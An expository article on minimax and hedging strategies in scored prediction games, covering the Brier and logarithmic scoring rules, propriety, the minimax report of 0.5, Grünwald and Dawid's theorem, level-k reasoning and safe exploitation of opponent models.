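# Minimax and hedging strategies in scored prediction games against an unknown opponent

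## The prediction game and how it is scored

In a scored prediction game, a player states a probability for what another party, the counterpart, is about to do, and a fixed formula computes a penalty from that probability and the counterpart's actual choice. The theory of such games draws on the study of scoring rules, a part of statistics that developed around weather forecasting, and on decision theory, which deals with choice when the odds may be unknown. Broadly, the player can work out what the counterpart will probably do and state a probability to match, or state a probability near one half to limit the penalty if the counterpart does something unexpected.

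In a single round, the counterpart chooses A or B. Before learning the choice, the player states a probability q for A, called the player's report. Let y be 1 if the counterpart chooses A and 0 if the counterpart chooses B. The player's loss is the squared error, (q − y)², which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Statisticians call it the Brier loss or Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau.

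| Report for A | Loss if the counterpart chooses A | Loss if the counterpart chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The more confident a player already is, the worse the trade-off from becoming more confident. Raising the forecast for A from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the penalty by 0.16 if A comes up and raises it by 0.24 if it does not. Going from 0.9 to 1 lowers the penalty by only 0.01 if A comes up and raises it by 0.19 if it does not.

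### Why a probability, and why the square

The player states a probability because counting correct guesses of A or B, though simpler, can hide how well a player understands the opponent. *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's course notes on forecasting, gives the example of two forecasters predicting events that happen 60% of the time. One knows the rate and the other believes the events are certain, but both bet "yes" every time and so get the same results. Games between two agents have the same problem. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer opponents, with two possible moves per round. Any forecast on the same side of 0.5 recommends the same move, so a model can win rounds with a poor estimate of what its opponent will do. For this reason, they also ran separate tests in which the models had to state a probability.

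When players state probabilities, the penalty has to make honest reporting their best strategy. Squared error, (q − y)², does this, but the distance between the report and the outcome, |q − y|, does not. Suppose a player thinks A has a 60% chance. Under the distance penalty, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 1 gives 0.4, so the player does best to feign certainty. Under squared error, the same two reports have expected losses of 0.24 and 0.40, so the player does better to report 0.6.

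A scoring rule is proper if a player can get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error is not proper.

### The expected loss

Suppose the counterpart chooses A with probability p. The player then loses (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is

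p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p².

The player cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how unpredictable the counterpart is. It is zero if the counterpart always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if both choices are equally likely. The report q affects the expected loss only through (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the player minimizes expected loss by reporting p.

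Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, works through an equivalent formula for medical researchers and points out that an error of a given size adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the true probability is. A report that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01, whether the opponent is predictable or erratic. He also warns against treating a score of zero as the mark of a good forecaster. In his simulations, where the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knew each one exactly still typically scored about 0.167.

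When q = 0.5, the term (q − p)² becomes (p − 0.5)², which is the average extra loss from answering 0.5 instead of p. For p = 0.9, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.09 and an answer of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, a difference of 0.16 per round. Over ten typical rounds, the honest player loses 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, for a total of 0.90, while a player who always answers 0.5 loses 2.5.

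The extra expected loss from reporting 0.5 instead of p shrinks quickly as p approaches 0.5. At p = 0.7 it is 0.04, and at p = 0.6 it is only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a short game. Moving only part of the way toward 0.5 also adds little loss. For example, reporting 0.8 when p is 0.9 adds 0.01.

When the opponent is a computer, experimenters can measure this loss directly because they can read p from the program. On one set of 60 short matches that Xie and colleagues used to test forecasts, the squared gap between p and 0.5 averaged about 0.059. A player who always answered 0.5 would have scored that much worse per round, on average, than one who knew the opponent's probabilities.

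### Belief and actual probability

Real players seldom know p. They have a belief, b, which may be wrong. Replacing p with b in the formula gives the loss that the player expects, and reporting b minimises it. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) cover the two readings of the formula, with p and with b, in separate exercises. In the exercise on honesty, a forecaster is tempted to report something other than his belief, but doing so can only increase the loss he expects. In the exercise on accuracy, two forecasters both report honestly, and the one whose belief matches the actual probability scores better in the long run.

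Propriety only gives forecasters an incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, take the expectation over the forecaster's own belief and object to calling that belief the "true" probability, since two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. A proper rule therefore gives a badly informed player an incentive to report a bad belief faithfully. Whether that player would have done better by reporting 0.5 depends on how far the belief b is from p.

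### Two kinds of player

The discussion so far assumes a player who cares about average loss. A predicting player does, and so forms a belief about the opponent and reports it, accepting an occasional loss of 0.81 in return for many losses of 0.01.

A minimax player picks the report whose worst entry in its row of the table is smallest. The worst entries are 0.25, 0.49, 0.81 and 1, so the player picks 0.5 from these four reports, and a short proof shows that 0.5 is also the minimax choice among all possible reports. This choice requires no beliefs about the opponent, and the loss is 0.25 whatever happens.

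This is consistent with propriety, because a strictly proper rule guarantees that honest reporting is optimal for players who minimise expected loss, but not for players with other goals. A minimax player who understands the scoring rule and is almost certain that the counterpart will choose A can still report 0.5.

Scores here are penalties, so lower is better throughout, but some authors reverse the scale, which can make the minimax player hard to recognise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent work treats it as a penalty. Zhang and Ding note that even the names can be confusing, since a forecaster wants a low "Brier score" but a high result on "Brier's quadratic scoring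 rule", and each is the negative of the other. Flipping the sign doesn't change the strategy. If the score is −(q − y)², the outcome with the largest loss also has the lowest score, so minimising the worst loss and maximising the worst score lead to the same report. The same is true of a score of 1 − (q − y)², which guarantees the minimax player 0.75.

### Hedging and sincere uncertainty

Two players both report 0.5. One believes that the counterpart will choose A with probability 0.9 but wants protection in case the counterpart chooses B. The other has concluded that A and B are equally likely. Both lose 0.25, so it is impossible to distinguish them by their reports or losses.

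Among players who report 0.5, only the one who believes 0.9 is hedging, which means reporting a probability nearer to 0.5 than one's belief. Given that belief, hedging worsens the player's expected score by 0.16. The player who believes 0.5 is reporting honestly and gives up nothing. A minimax player who never formed a belief isn't hedging either, because that player has declined to predict and has no prediction to hide.

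"Hedging" has a wider meaning in the forecasting literature. Jolliffe and Stephenson use it for any report that differs from the forecaster's belief. By their definition, the player who believed 60% but reported 1 under the plain-distance penalty was hedging. The narrower sense is more useful in a game where the safe report is 0.5, because it separates caution from exaggeration.

### Where the score comes from

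In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tried to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Weather services had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, and Brier complained that a forecaster could ignore the weather and choose whichever forecast would score well, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He thought a better scheme was possible for forecasts stated as probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

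Brier's illustration used ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another, but knew the overall frequency and said 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The scheme had some early critics at the Weather Bureau. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely the forecasters could predict rain with any confidence.

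His numbers are twice what the formula above gives because he added the squared errors for both categories. If the forecast for rain misses by 0.3, the forecast for no rain also misses by 0.3, so the two-sided score runs from 0 to 2. On the one-sided scale, his constant forecasts scored 0.21 and 0.22. The difference matches the expected-loss formula, which gives (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01.

Both forms are still in use. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the two-sided form, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A 70% forecast for something that then happens scores 0.18 there, compared with 0.09 in the table above. Hoessly, Jolliffe and Stephenson, and Xie and colleagues all use the one-sided form. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which compares forecasts of a football match, halves the sum of squares and makes it negative. With only two possible outcomes,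 this is the one-sided loss with its sign reversed, so higher scores are better.

The factor of two does not change which report is best, but it matters when reading other people's results. A one-sided score of 0.4 is worse than the score from always answering 0.5, while a two-sided score of 0.4 is better.

### When the event is someone's choice

Unlike the weather, a counterpart may have a stake in the player's prediction. In hide-and-seek, the hider gains exactly when the seeker guesses wrong, so a player who can work out what the counterpart wants has evidence that a record of past moves does not contain. The counterpart may also be reasoning about the player. Several of the opponents that Xie and colleagues programmed estimate what the other side will do next and choose accordingly, and the more elaborate ones model how the other side learns. Against these opponents, p can change from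 round to round in response to the player's habits, so a frequency from earlier rounds may already be out of date.

The expected-loss formula for a single round still holds, whatever the counterpart's motives and however much thought went into the choice. There is still some probability p when the player reports, and honestly reporting a correct belief still has the lowest expected loss. The derivation assumes that p stays fixed while the player considers different values of q, which is false if the counterpart sees the report before choosing. If the counterpart always chose whichever option the player forecast as more likely, anyone who reported 1 would get a perfect score, regardless of what they had believed beforehand. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when predictions can influence outcomes, the reports with the best expected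 score generally do not match the forecaster's beliefs.

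## Why minimising the worst-case loss leads to 0.5

A player who reports q loses (1 − q)² if the opponent chooses A and q² if the opponent chooses B, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the two. If q is above 0.5, then q² is above 0.25, and if q is below 0.5, then (1 − q)² is above 0.25. At q = 0.5 both losses are 0.25, so 0.5 is the only report that minimises the worst-case loss.

Raising q makes one loss smaller and the other larger, and the difference between them is q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1. The counterpart's choice changes the loss by 0.2 for a player who reports 0.6 and by 0.8 for a player who reports 0.9. At 0.5, the loss is 0.25 whatever the counterpart does, and game theorists call such a strategy an equaliser. If the counterpart chooses at random, the expected loss is still p × 0.25 + (1 − p) × 0.25 = 0.25. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, compares this to insurance, where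 a customer pays a premium for a guaranteed outcome. He calls the probability that equalises the losses "risk-free".

Equal losses are not enough to make a strategy minimax. A player who tosses a fair coin and reports 1 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected loss of 0.5 whether the counterpart chooses A or B. This is twice the loss from always reporting 0.5. Reporting 0.5 is also the best reply to a counterpart who chooses A half the time. No strategy has an expected loss below 0.25 against that counterpart, so no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below 0.25.

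### The zero-sum game

The same argument can be stated as a game in which the counterpart gains exactly what the player loses. The player picks q and the counterpart picks p, without seeing each other's choice. The expected loss is still p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the counterpart now tries to maximise it.

A saddle point of such a game is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Here it is q = 0.5 and p = 0.5. If p = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 + (q − 0.5)², so the player does worse with any report other than 0.5. If q = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25 for every p, so the counterpart can't raise it.

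Unless the player reports 0.5 and the counterpart chooses A with probability 0.5, one of them can do better by changing strategy. Suppose the counterpart chooses A with probability 0.7. The player's best reply is to report 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.21. But the counterpart can then raise the loss to 0.49 by always choosing B.

It also doesn't matter who commits first. If the player announces q first, they can hold the expected loss to 0.25 by choosing 0.5. If the counterpart announces p first, the player reports p and expects to lose p(1 − p), which the counterpart can raise to at most 0.25. The value of the game is therefore 0.25. The counterpart needs to randomise to achieve it, because a player who saw a definite choice of A or B would lose nothing.

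The player never gains by randomising. Suppose the player draws the report at random, with average m and variance v. If the counterpart chooses outcome y, the expected loss is (m − y)² + v, so reporting m every time lowers the expected loss by v. For example, a player who tosses a coin between 0.2 and 0.8 loses 0.04 or 0.64 if the counterpart chooses A, an average of 0.34. A player who reported 0.5 would have lost 0.25. Randomising adds to the loss because squared error is convex. Its graph bends upwards, so the average loss from two different reports is greater than the loss from their average.

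### When the player can only guess

If the player has to name A or B and loses 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, minimising the worst-case expected loss requires randomising. Any fixed guess could be wrong, so its worst-case loss is 1. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5 whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees an expected loss that low. This guarantee is weaker than the one from reporting 0.5 under the Brier loss. The coin-tosser still loses 1 in half of all rounds on average, and the guarantee fails if the opponent can see how the coin landed. A player who reports 0.5 loses 0.25 every time, even if the opponent knows the report in advance.

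Computer scientists use the guessing version of the game to study randomised algorithms, which make random choices. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) starts from a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. Under this principle, the lowest error rate that a randomised algorithm with limited resources can guarantee on every input equals the lowest that such an algorithm can achieve on the hardest random mixture of inputs.

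For their own theorem, Ben-David and Blais had the algorithms state a probability instead of an answer. They scored it with a proper rule under which a forecast of 0.5 earns 0 whether the answer is yes or no, which gives the algorithm a safe option that doesn't depend on chance. A forecast of 0.9 earns about 0.67 if the answer it favours is correct and −2 if that answer is wrong.

### Grünwald and Dawid's theorem

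The result for the Brier loss is a special case of a theorem in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004). The theorem applies to many kinds of decisions and connects two strategies for someone who doesn't know the true probabilities. One is to choose the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The other is to act as if the most uncertain of the probability distributions that might be true were the true one.

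Grünwald and Dawid measure the uncertainty of a distribution by its generalised entropy, which is the smallest expected loss that a player who knows the distribution can achieve. If the player estimates a number and the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the mean, and the generalised entropy is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the player gave to the actual outcome, the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

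Suppose the game has a saddle point, consisting of a distribution P* for the counterpart and an act for the player. The theorem then establishes that:

- P* has the greatest generalised entropy of all the distributions the counterpart might have;
- the player's act is a best reply to P*;
- the act is minimax, and the expected loss it guarantees is the generalised entropy of P*.

When the player reports a probability distribution and the scoring rule is strictly proper, the only best reply to P*, the distribution with the greatest generalised entropy, is to report P* itself. P* is therefore the minimax report.

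The saddle-point act is minimax. Any act's worst-case expected loss is at least its expected loss against P*. This is at least the generalised entropy of P*, which is by definition the smallest expected loss any act can have against P*. The saddle-point act's expected loss never exceeds this entropy, so no other act has a better worst case.

Some games have no saddle point, so the theorem needs conditions. Grünwald and Dawid give several sets of them. The simplest applies when there are finitely many outcomes and the loss is bounded. The set of possible distributions must then be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. The set of loss combinations that the player can achieve must be closed, so that the player can reach the lowest worst-case loss rather than only approach it. If the set of distributions is missing some of its boundary, P* may lie on the missing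 part. The prediction game meets these conditions because it has two outcomes, its losses are between 0 and 1, and both p and q can take any value from 0 to 1.

For the Brier loss, the generalised entropy is p(1 − p), the lowest expected loss any report can achieve when the event has probability p. It is largest at p = 0.5, and because the rule is strictly proper, the minimax report is also 0.5, which agrees with the direct proof. Grünwald and Dawid use the two-sided Brier score, so their entropy is twice as large but also peaks at 0.5.

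The guessing game shows why strict propriety matters here. Its generalised entropy is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which also peaks at 0.5. But against an opponent who chooses A half the time, every strategy is equally good, including guessing A every time. Grünwald and Dawid point out that finding P*, the distribution that maximises entropy, therefore doesn't help find the minimax strategy, which is to toss a fair coin.

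Babic relates a report's entropy to its risk, which he measures as the area between the two loss curves from the risk-free probability to that report. Under the Brier loss, a report of q has risk (q − 0.5)² and entropy q(1 − q), which always add up to 0.25. A report of 0.8, for instance, has a risk of 0.09 and an entropy of 0.16. Babic proves that risk and entropy have a constant sum under any strictly proper rule with a smooth entropy function. For a player who believes the report, the risk equals the extra loss they should expect if they answer 0.5 instead.

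### More than two outcomes

With K possible outcomes, the minimax report gives each a probability of 1/K. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so if outcome j occurs, the score is 1 − 2qⱼ + S, where qⱼ is the probability reported for j and S is the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. When every probability is 1/K, S is also 1/K, and the score is 1 − 1/K whichever outcome occurs. In any other report, S is greater than 1/K and at least one outcome has a probability below 1/K. If that outcome occurs, the score is worse than 1 − 1/K.

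For three outcomes, the guaranteed score is 2/3. Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) prove this case geometrically in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* and report how the strategy did in an online contest they ran. Participants stated probabilities for a win, a loss or a draw in each of the tournament's 64 matches. The researchers converted the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher is better. Giving one third to every result earned a guaranteed 66.7 points per match and ranked 59th. The winner, a statistical model, averaged 72.7.

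A strategy that put all its probability on one result, picked at random, came last in 71st place with 33.3 points per match. Its expected score is the same for every result, which makes it an equaliser, but it guarantees only half as many points as equal thirds, so Inácio and colleagues are mistaken in calling it the "randomized maximin strategy". As in the game with two outcomes, the player gains nothing by randomising.

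In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into K classes. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses Grünwald and Dawid's theorem to argue that, for inputs from outside the domain of the training data, the classifier's minimax output is 1/K for every class.

### Unequal stakes

The answer also changes if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose the loss is w₁(1 − q)² when the counterpart chooses A and w₀q² when the counterpart chooses B. As q rises, the first loss falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens when √w₁(1 − q) = √w₀q, which gives

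q = √w₁ / (√w₁ + √w₀).

With weights of 4 and 1, the minimax report is 2/3. The loss is 4 × 1/9 = 4/9 if the counterpart chooses A and 1 × 4/9 = 4/9 if the counterpart chooses B. A player who reported 0.5 would lose 1 if the counterpart chose A.

Weighting the outcomes this way makes the rule improper, so a player who believes A and B are equally likely minimises expected loss by reporting 0.8. The minimax report is therefore no longer the distribution with the greatest entropy. If p is the probability of A, the entropy is now 4p(1 − p)/(1 + 3p), which peaks at p = 1/3. But the best reply to an opponent who chooses A a third of the time is to report 2/3.

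A scoring rule can treat the two mistakes differently and still be proper. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk predictions. A doctor might treat every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with the harm of needless treatment. The ordinary Brier score amounts to averaging the harm from wrong decisions over all thresholds, weighting each equally. Putting more weight on the thresholds that matter in practice keeps the rule proper.

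Babic discusses a proper but asymmetric rule from the philosopher James Joyce. For a reported probability q, the loss is (1 − q)³ if the event happens and q²(3 − 2q)/2 if it does not. The two losses are equal, at about 0.19, when q is about 0.42, so this is the minimax report.

The safe report is below 0.5 because, at 0.5, the player loses 0.25 if the event does not happen and only 0.125 if it does. Leaning towards "no" therefore lowers the worst case. A player who is completely confident in the wrong answer loses 1 if the event happens and only 0.5 if it does not, but the safe report depends on how the losses compare near it, not at these extremes.

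A scorer can also choose an asymmetric rule because the outcomes are not equally common. *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) describes rules that Robert Winkler designed in 1994 to allow for starting points other than 50%. When one outcome is rare, 50% is a poor starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing special about the case.

### The logarithmic rule

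Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −ln of the probability the player gave to the opponent's actual choice. A report of 0.5 loses ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the opponent does. Any other report gives one of the two options a probability below 0.5 and loses more if the opponent chooses it. So the minimax report is again 0.5, although the simplest version of Grünwald and Dawid's theorem doesn't apply, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

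| Report for A | Worst Brier loss | Worst logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

An overconfident player can lose at most four times the safe loss under the Brier rule, but an unlimited amount under the logarithmic rule. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives an example with three outcomes, an imaginary match in which Brazil beat Ghana. A forecaster who was certain of a draw gets −1 on that article's Brier scale, the lowest possible score, and minus infinity on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster who gave each outcome a probability of one third gets −0.33 and −1.10, whatever the result. Equal probabilities are the safest report under both rules.

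The minimax report is 0.5 under any rule that treats A and B alike and gives a higher loss the less probability the player assigned to what happened. This holds even if the rule isn't proper. For example, the absolute distance |q − y| rewards exaggeration, but its worst-case loss is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is also smallest at 0.5.

### What the proof assumes about the counterpart

The proof uses only the scoring formula, not any fact about the counterpart. The zero-sum game includes a hostile opponent only as a way to find the worst case, and a real counterpart may not care about the player's score. Grünwald and Dawid assume that the other side, which they call Nature, ignores what the player does. A player who reports 0.5 also cannot learn from the loss whether the counterpart is hostile, because the loss is 0.25 either way.

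The proof also doesn't show that the counterpart is likely to choose A half the time. A minimax player's probability for an event depends on how the question divides the outcomes. The player gives a Brazil win a probability of 1/2 if the options are "win" and "not win", but 1/3 if they are "win", "draw" and "loss". Brazil's chances are the same in both cases, so these numbers can't both be estimates of them.

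Some philosophers have nevertheless used the worst case to argue about what people should believe. The principle of indifference holds that someone with no relevant evidence should consider every possibility equally likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, summarises his earlier argument for the principle, which is that under certain conditions on how to measure inaccuracy, only equal probabilities minimise the worst-case inaccuracy of a person's beliefs. Babic objects that this makes a substantial assumption, that errors in every direction are equally bad. *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) objects that choosing beliefs this way can make it impossible to learn from experience.

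Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, accepts a worst-case argument for the principle, based on logarithmic loss, but only as a practical reason to adopt equal probabilities, not as evidence that they are correct. He compares this to a cancer patient whose evidence puts her chance of survival somewhere between 0.56 and 0.86, and whose chances improve if she is confident. She has a good reason to believe the higher figure because the belief will help her, even though the evidence doesn't favour it. Similarly, someone with no evidence can adopt equal probabilities to limit losses, but the lack of evidence doesn't rule out other probabilities.

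Williamson's distinction fits the prediction game, where reporting 0.5 limits losses but ignores experience. A player who has seen the counterpart choose A a hundred times in a row but still treats every p from 0 to 1 as possible has the same minimax report as a player who has seen nothing. The report can differ from 0.5 only if the player rules out some values of p.

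## Predicting the counterpart and the cost of being wrong

A predicting player needs a single number for the chance that the counterpart will choose A. The player can list the kinds of counterpart they might face, estimate how common each kind is, and average the kinds' chances of choosing A, weighted by how common they are. Game theorists call these kinds "types", following John Harsanyi's work in the late 1960s, and call the estimated frequencies a "prior".

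Suppose 60% of counterparts choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.3. A player who cannot tell which type they have met should report

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Reporting 0.66 gives an expected loss of 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.224, only slightly below the 0.25 from reporting 0.5. The average loss is about 0.15 against the first type and about 0.34 against the second. A player who could tell the types apart would report 0.9 against the first and 0.3 against the second, for an expected loss of 0.138, so most of the possible improvement comes from identifying the type.

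A player who assumes that the counterpart belongs to the more common type and reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.282. This is worse than answering 0.5, even though the player has the right prior and has picked the more likely type.

The prior can also be wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes. The player may have learned the prior from situations unlike the present one, the counterpart may have changed, or the counterpart's true type may not be among those the player considers.

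### Incentives and levels of reasoning

If option A gives the counterpart a higher payoff than option B whatever anyone else does, a counterpart who understands the game will choose A. But many people don't work out what is best for them. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students each played two "beauty contests", in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. With two players the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose. Only six students chose zero in both contests. A forecaster who trusted the incentives and gave each student a 90% chance of choosing zero both times would have had an average Brier loss of about 0.74.

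Level-k reasoning models players who think about each other for only a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and may choose at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a large beauty contest with a target of two thirds of the average, level-0 players average 50, level-1 players choose about 33 and level-2 players choose about 22.

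In a game with two options, one more step of reasoning can reverse the prediction. Take hide-and-seek with two places, where level-0 players favour A 60% of the time:

| Level | Seeker looks in | Hider hides in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, 60% of the time | A, 60% of the time |
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | A | A |

A player who is sure that the hider is at level 2 reports 0 for A, and loses 1 if the hider is at level 3. It is safer to treat the levels as types and give each a probability. If 20% of hiders are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3, the probability of A is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.22. The whole table also depends on the assumption that level-0 players choose A 60% of the time. If they chose both places equally often, a level-1 player would have no reason to prefer either, and the model would make no prediction.

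*Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms*, by Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan, traces the model to work by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson and by Rosemarie Nagel in the mid-1990s. In a later variant, the cognitive hierarchy, each player assumes that opponents are a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below. The paper also describes an experiment by Brocas and colleagues, who hid the payoffs of a betting game in boxes that subjects had to click to open. The boxes that subjects opened showed whether they were considering their opponent's position. The subjects fell into clusters that roughly matched levels 1, 2 and 3.

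Pennock and colleagues study forecasters who bet against each other, where each one's profit is their own score, such as a Brier score, minus the average score of the others. In their model, every player believes they are one step ahead of everyone else, and everyone who joins expects to gain. The profits add up to zero, so at least one player is too optimistic. A predicting player who feels sure of having out-thought the counterpart has reason for caution, because the counterpart may feel the same.

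The right prior over levels depends on who the counterpart is. In three-player contests run by Barak and Costa-Gomes, students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude v2. Students who chose zero against the models often said they expected the models to reason well, but both models chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. If the students had been scored on the probability they gave to the models choosing low numbers, a high probability would have done badly.

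### When a prediction beats 0.5

Whether prediction pays depends on how far the report is from the counterpart's actual probability, p. A report of q adds (q − p)² to the unavoidable loss and a report of 0.5 adds (0.5 − p)², so q beats 0.5 on average exactly when p is nearer to q than to 0.5. The difference between the two losses is

(0.5 − p)² − (q − p)² = (q − 0.5)(2p − q − 0.5).

For a report above 0.5, this is positive when p is above (q + 0.5)/2, the midpoint between the report and 0.5.

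| Report for A | p must be above | Loss saved, relative to 0.5, if the counterpart chooses A | Loss added if the counterpart chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under squared-error loss, a player who reports a 0.9 probability that the counterpart will choose A does better on average than one who reports 0.5 if the true probability, p, is above 0.7. At p = 0.7, the reduction in loss over seven rounds in which the counterpart chooses A equals the extra loss over three rounds in which it chooses B and the player loses 0.81 each time. If the player misjudges the counterpart and p is really 0.1, the expected loss is 0.73, almost three times the 0.25 lost by reporting 0.5.

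Under this rule, an overconfident report still beats 0.5 if it overstates p by less than half of the report's own distance from 0.5. A player can report 0.9 when p is 0.75, which is a poor estimate, and still do better than by reporting 0.5. A report of 0.6 can overstate p by only 0.05, although less is at stake there too. Underconfidence never makes a report worse than 0.5. For example, a report of 0.6 beats 0.5 for every p above 0.55, including 1.

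The rule also shows how wrong the earlier prior could be before reporting 0.5 would have been better. The report of 0.66 beats 0.5 if p is above 0.58, which, with the same two types, requires the first type to make up more than about 47% of counterparts. The player assumed 60%, so the prior could overstate the first type's share by up to about 13 percentage points.

In richer games, strategies tailored to one opponent can fail badly against others. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modelled seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed a strategy to beat each model. Every strategy beat the program it was designed for. The strategy designed for a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. Yet all six strategies designed for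 the other programs lost to A60. Averaged over all the opponents, the best of the seven tailored strategies won 3 thousandths per hand, while a program that played close to the game's minimax strategy against every opponent won 56.

A minimax poker player profits when an opponent blunders, but a player who reports 0.5 in the prediction game gains nothing from the counterpart's mistakes.

### Capping the worst loss

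A player can also use a prediction while limiting the damage if it is wrong. The worst-case loss from a report of q is (0.5 + d)², where d is the distance between q and 0.5. To keep this at or below 0.25 + ε, where ε is the extra loss that the player is willing to risk, the report must satisfy

|q − 0.5| ≤ √(0.25 + ε) − 0.5.

With ε = 0.11, the square root is 0.6, so the player can report anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Expected loss grows with the distance between the report and the belief, so the best choice in this range is the belief itself, or the nearest end of the range if the belief lies outside it. The player with a belief of 0.66 reports 0.6. So does a player with a belief of 0.9, for whom different caps work out as follows:

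| ε | Report | Worst-case loss | Expected loss if p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The first steps away from 0.5 reduce expected loss the most relative to the risk they add. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7, halfway to 0.9, achieves three quarters of the possible reduction and adds less than half of the extra worst-case loss. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces expected loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.17 to the worst-case loss.

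Li and colleagues studied the same trade-off in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. They measured the first player's shortfall against a player who knew the opponent's true probabilities. The "missed opportunity" is the largest shortfall when the player's belief is correct, and the "risk" is the largest shortfall when the belief can be anything. A player who follows the belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin has a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ. The two add up to 2, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on either value without worsening the other.

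The trade-off is more favorable under the Brier loss than in matching pennies. If the player moves a fraction λ of the way from 0.5 to the belief, the missed opportunity is (1 − λ)²/4 and the risk is (1 + λ)²/4. At λ = 0 both are 0.25, and at λ = 1 they are 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 they are about 0.06 and 0.56. Moving halfway therefore removes three quarters of the missed opportunity and adds about 42% of the extra risk of fully trusting the belief, whereas in matching pennies it removes half of the missed opportunity and adds half of the extra risk.

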